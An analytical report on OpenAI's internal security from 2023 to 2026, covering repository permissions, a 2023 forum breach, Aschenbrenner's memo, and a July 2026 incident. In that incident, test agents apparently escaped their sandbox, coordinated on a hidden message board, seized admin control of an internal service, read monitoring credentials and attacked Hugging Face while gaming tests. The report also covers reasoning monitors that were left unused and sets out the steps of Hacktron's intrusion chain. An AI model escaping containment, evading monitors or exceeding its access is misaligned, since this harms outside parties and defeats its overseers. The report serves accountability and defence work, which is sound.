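Folder-level permissions let a company hide parts of a single repository. The systems used at Google and Meta support this, as do some commercial products. For example, Diversion's *Granular permissions* describes how a company can restrict reading, writing and merging for individual files and folders. But an engineer may be unable to build a program that depends on code in a hidden folder. The company can supply a prebuilt version of the hidden code, but then the engineer can't read that code when something goes wrong. Someone also has to update the access lists as people change teams. Coding agents become less useful too, since they should not be able to read more than the people who use them.

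Short-lived access means that permissions expire unless someone renews them. GitHub can already issue programs access keys that expire after an hour. Avakian recommends short-lived keys for coding agents too, along with separate identities so that an agent does not inherit all of its user's permissions. Expiry stops a thief from using an old key for months, but it is much less useful against someone who works quickly. Copying 25 gigabytes in an hour requires only about seven megabytes per second, which many home internet connections can manage. Engineers also have to log in or request access more often, and a long automated job may fail when its key expires.

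Download alerts warn the security team when an account copies an unusual amount of code, but it is hard to decide what counts as unusual. Anthropic's automated tests alone fetched code about 25 million times a day, according to Willison. OpenAI's Pando sends out nearly a petabyte a day, according to Nesbitt, so one stolen copy of 25 gigabytes would add about 0.0025% to the total. OpenAI therefore has to compare each account's downloads with that account's usual downloads. Even that may not help if engineers regularly download the entire repository, as a standard Git setup encourages.

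Alerts work better if people normally download very little. Google developed a system that lets engineers browse the whole repository while storing only the files they have modified, and an average workspace had fewer than ten. An engineer who suddenly copied 100,000 files would stand out. Anthropic has moved in the same direction with Scion, the system it built to replace Git. According to InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026), this leaves less code on engineers' own machines but makes them more dependent on a connection to the server. False alarms also take up the time of security staff and of the engineers who have to explain what they were doing.

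### How OpenAI's practice compares with Google's

Google also gave its engineers broad access to its code. According to the Google article, all full-time engineers could see more than 99% of the files in the company's main repository.

Google could restrict access to individual files, and it used tighter controls for some important configuration files and for algorithms critical to its business. The restricted files made up less than 1% of the repository, but they could have numbered in the millions because the repository held about a billion files. Google also recorded who read each file, so if someone added sensitive data by mistake, administrators could remove it and check whether anyone had already opened it.

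OpenAI's separate repositories serve the same purpose as Google's restricted files. The available accounts don't show which company was more careful, because they don't establish what each one restricted or whether OpenAI also recorded who read its code. Google's figures are also more than ten years old, from before AI agents could search a codebase.

The Google engineers cautioned that a monorepo suits companies with an open culture and would work badly where groups hide large parts of the code from each other. A frontier lab has more reason than most software companies to restrict access internally. A few files of its training code could improve a competitor's next model, while much of an ordinary company's code is of little use to a competitor without that company's customers and data.

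Anthropic has similar secrets and has kept a monorepo, but it built its own system, Scion, to manage access to the code. Scion's features include folder-level access, according to a Databricks engineer whose comments Nesbitt summarises. Seven people built Scion, and Anthropic completed the move from Git in five months, according to Willison. They had help from AI models that did not exist in 2022, when a similar project would have been a much bigger burden for OpenAI.

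Companies could put sensitive projects in separate repositories long before then, without new software. The employees' criticism is therefore strongest for any sensitive work that OpenAI left in the monorepo even though only a few people needed access to it. For ordinary product code, OpenAI could reasonably have decided that the convenience was worth the risk.

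## The 2023 break-in and the memo to the board

In early 2023 a hacker stole some of OpenAI's know-how, apparently without accessing its code repositories. The New York Times revealed the break-in on 4 July 2024, in a report that also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that the hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its AI from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies.

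### What the hacker reached

The same two people said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI. OpenAI said the break-in had not affected any source code repositories and that it had "identified and fixed" the security issue, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's latest reputation problem* (2024). That statement confirms the break-in, but the claim that the hacker took design details still depends on the two anonymous people. OpenAI did not deny that claim in its replies to the Times or Business Insider.

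Nobody has said publicly which discussions the hacker copied, so the value of the stolen material is hard to judge. The discussions could have included anything from working methods for training a model to complaints about delays. Some may have been valuable because of when the break-in happened. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its size, architecture or training method, and employees may have been discussing those details, which competitors wanted to know.

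OpenAI's assurance about its source code is also inconclusive, because a thief who has learned an important idea may not need the code.

### Why OpenAI kept quiet

Executives told employees about the break-in at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and also informed the board. OpenAI later confirmed this in an email quoted in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). The executives did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

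They kept the news from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, the Times's two sources said. This is reasonable, because people need to hear about a theft of their own data so that they can change their passwords or watch for fraud, but they can do nothing about a theft of OpenAI's research. However, the silence also meant that other labs and the government could not learn from the incident. *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach*, a response from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, called on Congress to make AI companies disclose breaches.

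The executives also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the incident a threat to national security. This is a weaker reason for not telling the FBI. Breaking into a company's computers is a crime whoever does it, and OpenAI could have told the FBI without telling the public. The FBI might also have been able to check the executives' belief about the hacker. OpenAI has not explained how it reached that conclusion, and "no known ties" could mean that it searched thoroughly and found none or that it did not search very far. A hacker who works alone can also sell the stolen material to a government later.

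The decision looks better by the standards of the time. Even in mid-2024, the Times saw little evidence that AI models were a significant national security risk. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the paper that the theft of Anthropic's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society, though it might speed up a bad actor's later work. That risk matters more when know-how is stolen, because know-how stays useful longer than a finished model.

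Some employees were not reassured by the executives' own explanation of the break-in. According to the Times, the news made them fear that China or another adversary could steal OpenAI's technology, and it led to questions about how seriously the company took security.

### Aschenbrenner's account of the memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023, in his early twenties, after working for a charity funded by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He worked on the new "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*). His job did not include protecting the company's secrets.

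The Times reported that after the break-in, Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo about theft by foreign states, particularly China. The memo is not public. The fullest description comes from his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which SecurityWeek dates to 4 June 2024.

In the interview, Aschenbrenner said he had called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights or key algorithmic secrets from foreign actors. He first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of members of leadership, who mostly told him it was helpful. After what he called a major security incident a few weeks later, he shared the memo with a couple of board members.

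He said it became clear within days that leaders were very unhappy with him for going to the board. He had the impression that the board had "hassled" them about security. The human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing the memo. He said someone from the department told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

No second witness has publicly confirmed the conversation with human resources. The Times noted that US federal law and California law prevent OpenAI from excluding people because of their nationality, which may help explain the remark. A human resources officer might have read a memo about Chinese spies as an attack on Chinese colleagues. But a company can restrict access to its secrets without treating anyone differently by nationality, and Aschenbrenner has said nothing about the memo to suggest that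 he asked for more than better protection.

His account also corrects the Times on a small point. He gave the memo to "a couple of board members", not necessarily to the whole board. It is also unclear whether they served before or after OpenAI replaced most of its directors in November 2023, because he did not give a date.

Aschenbrenner made a broader complaint in the same interview. When he raised security problems, he said, leaders would tell him that security was their top priority, but when it came to spending serious resources or accepting trade-offs for basic measures, they did not give it priority. He did not say which measures he had in mind. (He later developed his views on state espionage in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*.)

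### Was there a second incident?

The dates make it doubtful that the "major security incident" was the break-in of early 2023. The Times assumed it was, writing that Aschenbrenner had alluded to the breach on a podcast.

| Date | Event | Who gives the date |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | A hacker enters the messaging systems | The Times's two sources |
| April 2023 | Executives tell staff | The Times's two sources |
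| July 2023 | OpenAI sets up the superalignment team | The Logic |
| 2023, after he joined | Aschenbrenner writes the memo | Aschenbrenner |
| A few weeks after the memo | The "major security incident"; he goes to board members | Aschenbrenner |
| By 12 April 2024 | OpenAI dismisses him | The Logic, citing The Information |
| 4 June 2024 | He tells his side in the interview with Patel | SecurityWeek |
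| 4 July 2024 | The Times reveals the break-in | Fortune |

OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company had dealt with the break-in before Aschenbrenner joined. This fits with his statement to Patel that OpenAI dismissed him just before his "cliff", when an employee's first shares become his own. At technology companies, the cliff usually comes after one year. If OpenAI followed that custom, he joined after April 2023, when executives had probably already told the staff about the break-in.

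But Aschenbrenner also said that he wrote the memo while at OpenAI and that the incident came a few weeks later. If both he and OpenAI have the order right, he must have meant a different incident that nobody has publicly identified. Otherwise, he either learned of the early break-in late or confused the order of events when he described it a year afterwards.

According to a footnote to the transcript, an item once linked at that point was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant, which slightly supports the idea of a separate incident. But the footnote does not identify the item, and the interview came out a month before the Times report, so the link may have led to something unrelated.

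A separate incident seems more likely than not, because Aschenbrenner was specific about the order of events and OpenAI could date the break-in from its records. If there was one, OpenAI had two serious security incidents in about a year, and the public learned details of only the earlier one. But Aschenbrenner did not describe the second incident, so it is not evidence of how good or bad OpenAI's defences were.

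Two other reports can mislead readers. Business Insider called Aschenbrenner a former board member and wrote that his memo detailed the major security incident, but by his account he wrote the memo before the incident happened. Cyber Daily's *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (2024) puts his dismissal in the autumn of 2024. Cyber Daily is Australian, so this fits April, but readers in the northern hemisphere could take it to mean September or later.

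### Two explanations for the dismissal

The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, first reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Logic's *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* (Hemmadi, 2024) noted that OpenAI had not immediately responded to a request for comment. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

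The Information wrote that it was unclear what the two had leaked. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, wrote that Aschenbrenner had allegedly leaked to journalists, but Aschenbrenner describes OpenAI's accusation differently. He says the leak was a brainstorming document about the preparations, safety measures and security measures that OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything the human brain can. He says he had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback.

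This document was separate from the security memo, though both dealt with security. Aschenbrenner said he had checked the document for sensitive material before sharing it and had removed a reference to a future computing cluster. It still linked to internal slides, but the link did not work for outsiders. When he pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He replied that OpenAI had already published a four-year planning horizon when it announced the superalignment team. He also said that sharing safety ideas with outside researchers was normal at the company.

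According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI also complained that he had not been forthcoming during the investigation, because he did not at first remember whom he had sent the document to. He said it also objected to his discussing policy with outsiders, including his opinion that governments would eventually take over AGI development.

His own account gives the memo a larger role. He told Patel that OpenAI had explicitly named the security memo as a major reason for his dismissal. When Patel asked about this, he said more precisely that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him rather than warning him because he already had a warning for sharing the memo.

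Bourgeois told the Times that the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of the break-in.

The two explanations are partly compatible. OpenAI may have started the investigation because of a suspected leak, then dismissed him instead of warning him again because he had already received a warning. In that case, OpenAI could say that his concerns did not lead to his departure, and he could say that he would have kept his job if he had not taken the memo to the board.

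Izmailov's dismissal favours OpenAI's version, since the company fired him at the same time on the same grounds and nobody has reported that he wrote a security memo. In Aschenbrenner's favour, his account is specific, and he apparently gave up a lot to tell it. He said he refused to sign an agreement attached to OpenAI equity worth close to a million dollars because he wanted to speak freely. However, he soon started an investment fund that relies on his reputation for foresight about AI, so he had reasons to want people to believe he had been right.

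Company politics may also have played a part in the dismissal of Aschenbrenner, who told the Times he thought it was politically motivated. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter supporting Altman, but Aschenbrenner did not. He said that before his dismissal, a lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had done during those events. If loyalty was the real issue, the case is weak evidence that OpenAI punished people for warning about security.

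Aschenbrenner's manner may not have helped. A current OpenAI researcher told Goldman that he was willing to anger his superiors "to a degree I found alarming", and Aschenbrenner admitted to Patel that he had not always been diplomatic. Others admired the same quality, including Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, who was impressed that he took responsibility for pushing neglected projects forward.

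Goldman also reported that two people said they had overheard Aschenbrenner at a holiday party telling Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Both men denied it through spokespeople, and Goldman wrote that the alleged remark had nothing to do with Aschenbrenner's dismissal. If the story is true, Aschenbrenner was careless with the kind of information he wanted the company to protect, but that would not make the memo wrong. If anything, it would be an example of how easily company information leaks in conversation.

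The warning letter and the record of the dismissal meeting would probably settle most of this, but neither is public. SecurityWeek thought the memo was a more likely reason for the dismissal than the leak. The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that the warning over the memo probably counted against him. It is not known whether OpenAI would have dismissed him without the warning.

### Matt Knight's reply

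Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. He said it was still working to understand the risks and become more resilient. On foreign talent, he said OpenAI needed the best minds and that this came with some risks, which the company had to figure out.

The break-in is a partial test of Knight's claim because it happened within months of ChatGPT's launch at the end of November 2022. Whatever OpenAI had invested by then did not keep a hacker out of its internal messages. The hacker did not reach the code or the models. Knight's team may deserve credit for that, but it is very weak evidence of good security if the hacker never tried to reach them.

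Knight did not say how much OpenAI had spent, or on what. Aschenbrenner complained that OpenAI's defences could not stop a foreign state, and a company can invest in security for years and still be unable to do that. RAND said in 2024 that no lab could yet meet the standard for stopping the most capable states, so his complaint would have been true of every frontier lab, at least for those states. His phrase "egregiously insufficient" is a stronger criticism, and outsiders would need the memo to check which weaknesses he meant.

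### How far the episode supports the 2026 report

Aschenbrenner's memo is good evidence for the Reuters report's claim that employees took security concerns to top leaders and the board. He says under his own name that he gave the memo to both, and OpenAI has acknowledged that he raised concerns. By his account, the board members put pressure on management afterwards, although he thought the main consequence for him was a reprimand.

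The memo cannot support the claim that staff gave such warnings before ChatGPT, because Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI months after the launch. It also records only one person's concerns. Employees questioned OpenAI's seriousness after the April 2023 meeting, which suggests that he was not alone in his worries, but the Times did not say how many did so or whether any complained to management.

Aschenbrenner partly supports the complaint by Reuters' sources that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. He said that security lost out when it required resources or trade-offs, but in that passage he did not say what it lost out to. OpenAI disputes his description of its security. Aschenbrenner may also be one of Reuters' five sources.

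The break-in is stronger evidence for the claim that outsiders could obtain sensitive information with relative ease. OpenAI said it believed the hacker was a private individual, which was reassuring for national security but reflected badly on the company's defences. If one person without a government's help could copy details of OpenAI's technology, a foreign intelligence service could probably have done the same. However, the hacker may have been very skilled, and a single success does not show that the break-in was easy.

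Reuters' sources worried about research documents on GitHub and Slack. By early 2023, a hacker had exploited a similar weakness at OpenAI, where employees had put valuable know-how in a discussion forum. The Times did not name the forum's software. AsiaOne's copy of the report suggests that some employees were already worried about this weakness in 2022. If so, their concern was justified.

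## The employee warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Aschenbrenner feared that spies would get into OpenAI. Two employees who later emailed executives were worried that OpenAI was not watching its own AI models closely enough during tests. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models left their test environment and attacked another company.

### The emails and the reply

The New York Times article of 29 September 2026, by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, gives two purposes for the monitoring that the employees found inadequate. According to the copy in The Straits Times, OpenAI needed it to find out how advanced its newest models were and to secure them. (Monitoring here means checking what a model does while it works. This matters most for AI agents, which can act for hours without a person's involvement.)

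Executives answered by citing the release schedule. The Times saw messages from this exchange, but the claim that OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards comes only from the employees.

The Times paraphrased the emails, dated them only to "months before" the attack, and did not name the "top executives" who received them. A longer version of the article is available in Chinese as 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). In it, OpenAI employees say that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many everyday security decisions, while Sam Altman was not deeply involved. Brockman and Stuckey are therefore plausible recipients, but nobody has reported that either received the emails or wrote the reply.

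The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. If "months" means at least two, the employees wrote by early May. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI's staff first noticed models breaking the rules of their test environment in late May. The two employees were therefore probably pointing out a gap in monitoring without having seen a model do anything alarming.

They were not the only ones to complain. According to 凤凰网, the two said staff had been raising possible security problems in testing for months. Messages seen by the Times also show employees asking whether the software OpenAI used to manage its everyday security had vulnerabilities. The two said the company either ignored such questions or acted too slowly. The second charge is milder, since it implies that OpenAI did respond to some of the warnings.

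Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company takes every security report or concern seriously and has internal channels for them. He said OpenAI had been improving its security as its models became more capable but recognised that it needed to move faster. He said it had also slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. In the published versions of his reply, Pusateri does not dispute that the employees sent the emails or that executives answered as reported.

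### The attack in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, took part in the attack. The research model did most of the damage.

Agents running on these models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI said they were trying to succeed at the tests in ways it had not intended.

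Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 of these agents had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### The signs OpenAI missed

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, describes several occasions in the weeks before the attack when staff saw part of the problem.

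| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
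| 4 to 6 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, and staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and tightened access |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
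| 19 to 21 July | A security alert led to an investigation | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day |

The response to the June alert is the hardest to excuse, because by then the responders had worked out that agents were passing messages to each other and using an internal service to move around the network. OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. They may have believed the agents were still contained, or regarded odd behaviour as normal in a hacking test.

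A week later, the leaders who dealt with the overloaded service did not know the message board existed, although people elsewhere in the company had known about it since late May and the June responders had found it too. In May and June, the information apparently did not reach the people who needed it, whereas the emails show executives hearing a concern and deciding not to act on it.

OpenAI was slightly inconsistent about how much blame it accepted. In its technical report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should" instead of "could". It also acknowledged there that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs had contributed to the incident.

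The admission about monitoring best supports the two employees. OpenAI had software that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of cheating or other misbehaviour. The company used it on many of its most important training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimated that the August version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

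That estimate probably overstates how well the monitoring would have worked in the spring, because OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June staff received one and let the test continue. Still, it is hard to argue that monitoring was adequate when OpenAI had a relevant tool and did not use it on hacking tests.

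### What OpenAI left out

Forlini noted in Fortune that OpenAI had not published the prompt (the test instructions) it gave the agents. The makers of the test provide standard prompts, but companies can change them. Without the prompt, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI told the agents to stay within certain limits or encouraged them to try anything that might work. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's question about this.

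Forlini also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's July report. It contained no code and none of the striking examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference earlier in August. The missing messages matter less than the missing code, because OpenAI quoted several such messages in the post it published alongside the report.

The limits on the outside review are a more serious problem for judging the employees' warnings. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That excludes the observations in May, the June alert and the overloaded service, so the only detailed account of the signs OpenAI missed is its own. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected to the one-week limit in a letter of 9 September (U.S. Senate, 2026), citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms. METR thanked OpenAI for about 1,300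 agent transcripts and called the access an excellent precedent.

OpenAI did not disclose the two employees' emails in August either, since the Times wrote a month later that the exchange was previously unreported. A technical report need not cover internal correspondence, but a reader of OpenAI's account could conclude that the company had only failed to recognise some technical signals, when employees had also told executives that the monitoring was inadequate. The August account also did not cover an earlier incident involving a German wiki site, which some staff had known about for weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in September.

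### Release dates and Brockman's explanation

The executives' reply is the clearest evidence that release dates influenced how OpenAI ran its tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, told the Times that the company's security seemed very bad and its training practices sloppy. He added that other AI companies were not much better. Kokotajlo knows OpenAI's culture, but he left about two years before the attack, so he could not have seen how the company prepared these tests.

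There is a reasonable case for testing quickly. OpenAI uses these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before its public release, and a company in a hurry could skip them, which would be worse. The executives may have thought that closer monitoring would delay the tests without making them much safer. But their reply, as the Times reported it, was about the schedule and included no argument that the existing monitoring was good enough.

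The link between release dates and the attack is also uncertain, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype with no release date. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released by late August, played a smaller part. Release pressure could still have contributed if it led OpenAI to neglect monitoring in a test environment that both models used, but the published evidence does not establish this.

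Brockman explained the attack differently. At a July meeting with journalists in New York, he suggested that models were becoming so capable that companies struggled to measure everything the models could do (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). He later said that OpenAI had underestimated its models' hacking skills (The Next Web, *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*).

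Brockman's July remark may honestly describe how surprised OpenAI was. It also resembles the employees' earlier complaint that OpenAI was not monitoring the tests well enough to gauge how advanced its models were. If executives had already heard that they might be underestimating the models, surprise is a weaker excuse. Brockman made the remark two months before the emails became public, so he was not responding to them.

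Some evidence suggests that staff could influence such decisions. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that employees had until then been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the attack. Their account is credible because they had little reason to flatter the company, but it is compatible with the Times report, in which the two employees were free to write to executives and were still turned down.

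On 28 September, the day before the Times article appeared, OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns. It is unclear whether researchers' concerns could have stopped a release before the attack.

### Did the employees predict the attack?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the emails were damning. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), he predicted that the Times's headline would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit over the attack and compared the case to the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision.

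The comparison with Ford goes further than the published evidence allows. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the problem with the tank. As far as anyone has reported, the two employees said only that OpenAI was not monitoring its tests properly, not that agents would cooperate, get onto the internet and break into another company. The observations in late May and the alert in June are closer to Ford's crash tests, because by then staff had seen agents breaking the rules. But nobody has reported that the executives who answered the emails knew about either.

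The subject of the warning is slightly uncertain. The employees wanted monitoring to "secure the models" (the Times's paraphrase), which could mean stopping the models from getting out or stopping thieves from stealing them. The first reading fits the attack much better. It seems obvious because the Times put the emails and the attack side by side, but it might be less so to someone who saw only the emails.

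Hindsight also affects which warnings become known. Employees at a large AI company presumably complain about many things, and most complaints never make the news. After an attack, reporters look for the ones that seem to match it, and the people who sent them have a reason to come forward. A matching email is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than it would be if these two employees had sent the only warning that year.

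However, even without foreseeing the attack, executives could have seen that the tests deserved close monitoring. OpenAI was giving capable agents difficult hacking tasks with some safeguards off. The SL5 draft, to which OpenAI's security chief contributed, had already treated AI models as possible insider threats in March. OpenAI already used monitoring software elsewhere, so it would not have had to invent any, although running it on more tests would have taken more computing power.

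The employees correctly predicted how OpenAI would fail, though not what its models would do. The company learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face a week after the attack ended. Better monitoring would have given it a good chance of finding out sooner and perhaps of stopping the attack.

Monitoring might not have been enough. 凤凰网 reported that in September one of OpenAI's models got past newly added protections and reached the internet, and that a review found earlier cases nobody had noticed. Monitoring also would not have removed the cause of the behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* emphasised that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment. No published version of the emails mentions training.

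The full emails would show whether the employees named the hacking tests and asked for the reasoning monitor, or made a general request for more oversight. The executives' reply would look much worse in the first case. State investigators may eventually get the emails. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and officials in other states asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

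### Keeping models in and thieves out

Reuters' sources mostly worried about people getting hold of OpenAI's secrets, while the two employees seem to have worried mainly about what the models might do. These concerns call for partly different remedies. Moving sensitive code to a separate repository would not stop an agent from attacking Hugging Face, and software that reads a model's reasoning would not catch an employee photographing a document.

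But the same weaknesses can help both a thief and an agent. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, Axios reported. A human intruder with the same access could have read them too. In its report, OpenAI listed least privilege and the separation of systems among the basic defences that still matter against agents. Someone worried about open access to code and documents would ask for the same defences.

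The two sets of complaints overlap most directly in the test environments. Regular security reviews, which Reuters' sources found lacking, might have uncovered some of the weaknesses the agents used, and monitoring might have caught the agents using them. A company that neglected both would have had only the environment's barriers to rely on.

Some of the same people probably also made the decisions. If Brockman and Stuckey made many of the everyday security decisions, complaints in 2026 about theft and about model testing could both have reached them. This does not apply to the earlier complaints, which were made when OpenAI had a different head of security. The two kinds of work also need some of the same engineers, many of whom OpenAI moved to security only after the attack.

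The emails add most to the Reuters report on the question of speed, because executives themselves gave the release schedule as their reason for continuing. That makes the employees' impression of management's priorities more believable for 2026, but a single exchange about testing doesn't show how managers responded to earlier complaints about code, documents or spies.

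## Intrusions from outside, 2024 to 2026

In July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three security researchers broke into OpenAI in a test. Their test is the best public evidence of how far an outsider could get, because they published a timeline of what they did and OpenAI confirmed the flaw on its side. OpenAI has also disclosed, in much less detail, a failed phishing campaign in 2024 and a theft of credentials (passwords or access keys) in May 2026.

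| | SweetSpecter, 2024 | TanStack, May 2026 | Hacktron, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Suspected China-based group | Unnamed attackers | Three researchers from a security start-up |
| Entry point | Emails to staff with malicious attachments | A widely used software library | OpenAI's community forum |
| What they reached | Nothing, according to OpenAI | Two employee devices and some credentials from code repositories | Employees' ChatGPT accounts and the monorepo |
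| What stopped them | OpenAI's existing email security | OpenAI isolated the affected systems | They stopped on their own |
| Who disclosed it | OpenAI, in October 2024 | OpenAI, within days | Hacktron and the Wall Street Journal, almost eight weeks later |

### How Hacktron got in

Hacktron AI sells AI-assisted security testing, according to its website. In 2026 Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini began looking for weaknesses at frontier labs on its behalf. They describe the result in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), published under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob. They had noticed that people could log in to OpenAI's help forum with their OpenAI accounts, and suspected that whoever controlled the forum could get into other OpenAI services too.

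They were right. At each step, one system accepted something from another without enough checking:

1. The forum accepted pictures from its users and passed some of them to an image-reading program with a known flaw. This gave the researchers control of the forum's server, which OpenAI rents from a company called Discourse.
2. The server held login tokens, digital passes that save people from entering a password each time. OpenAI accepted these tokens in ChatGPT and Codex as well as on the forum.
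3. Some of the tokens belonged to OpenAI employees, so the researchers could use those employees' accounts. The employees didn't have to click on anything.
4. One employee had connected Codex, the coding agent, to OpenAI's GitHub. GitHub accepted instructions from that employee's Codex, and this opened the monorepo.

OpenAI was not mainly to blame for the first step. According to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026), the makers of the image program had fixed the flaw about a year earlier. But they had not labelled the change as a security fix, and Debian, the operating system under the forum, had not adopted it. *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (Cornelißen, 2026) checked Hacktron's account against the official security notices and found that one had described the flaw on 19 May. Attackers who read such notices therefore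 had 67 days to exploit the flaw before Hacktron did.

The second step was OpenAI's own mistake, and the more serious one. Under the principle of least privilege, a forum token should open only the forum. Had OpenAI followed that rule, the researchers would have gained control of only a help forum. 金融界's *Claude帮黑客攻进OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later limited what forum tokens can open and cancelled the affected ones.

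The last two steps worked as OpenAI had designed them. Codex is supposed to have access to GitHub, and engineers are supposed to have access to the code. These steps are harder to fix because OpenAI would have to take away access its engineers use every day.

### The timetable

Hacktron's researchers found the weak point in the forum on 23 July and had access to the monorepo on 25 July. By 06:00 UTC that day they controlled the forum, and between 08:00 and 10:00 they reported this through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Between 13:30 and 15:30 they got into an employee's account and proposed a change to the monorepo. They then told OpenAI what they had done and stopped. At 22:49, roughly 14 hours after the first report, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its part of the problem.

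OpenAI repaired the login system in fourteen hours, which is fast for one that so many people use. The researchers had stopped more than seven hours before OpenAI confirmed the fix, and no published account mentions an alarm that caught them. The route was still open when they moved on to the employee's account, at least three and a half hours after sending their first report. An attacker who didn't report the flaw could have had access for much longer.

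Deutscher dates the episode to June, but Hacktron's timetable and the other reports date it to July. Discourse says it fixed its flaw on 25 July, the day it learned of the problem, while rootxharsh and colleagues write that a fix was ready on 27 July. Discourse may have protected the forums it hosts before preparing the fix for everyone else.

### What the researchers could have read

The proposed change edited a documentation file to add a line with Hacktron's name and links to the researchers' social media accounts. 张 reports in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛* that OpenAI did not accept the change. Hacktron says it chose this form of proof so that its researchers would not learn anything sensitive.

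Reports differ on whether the researchers read any code. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) says they stopped without examining it. 张 writes that they read files through ChatGPT, while 凤凰网's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026) says only that they could have. OpenAI reviewed its GitHub records and found "limited reads" of code changes and metadata such as file names and dates.

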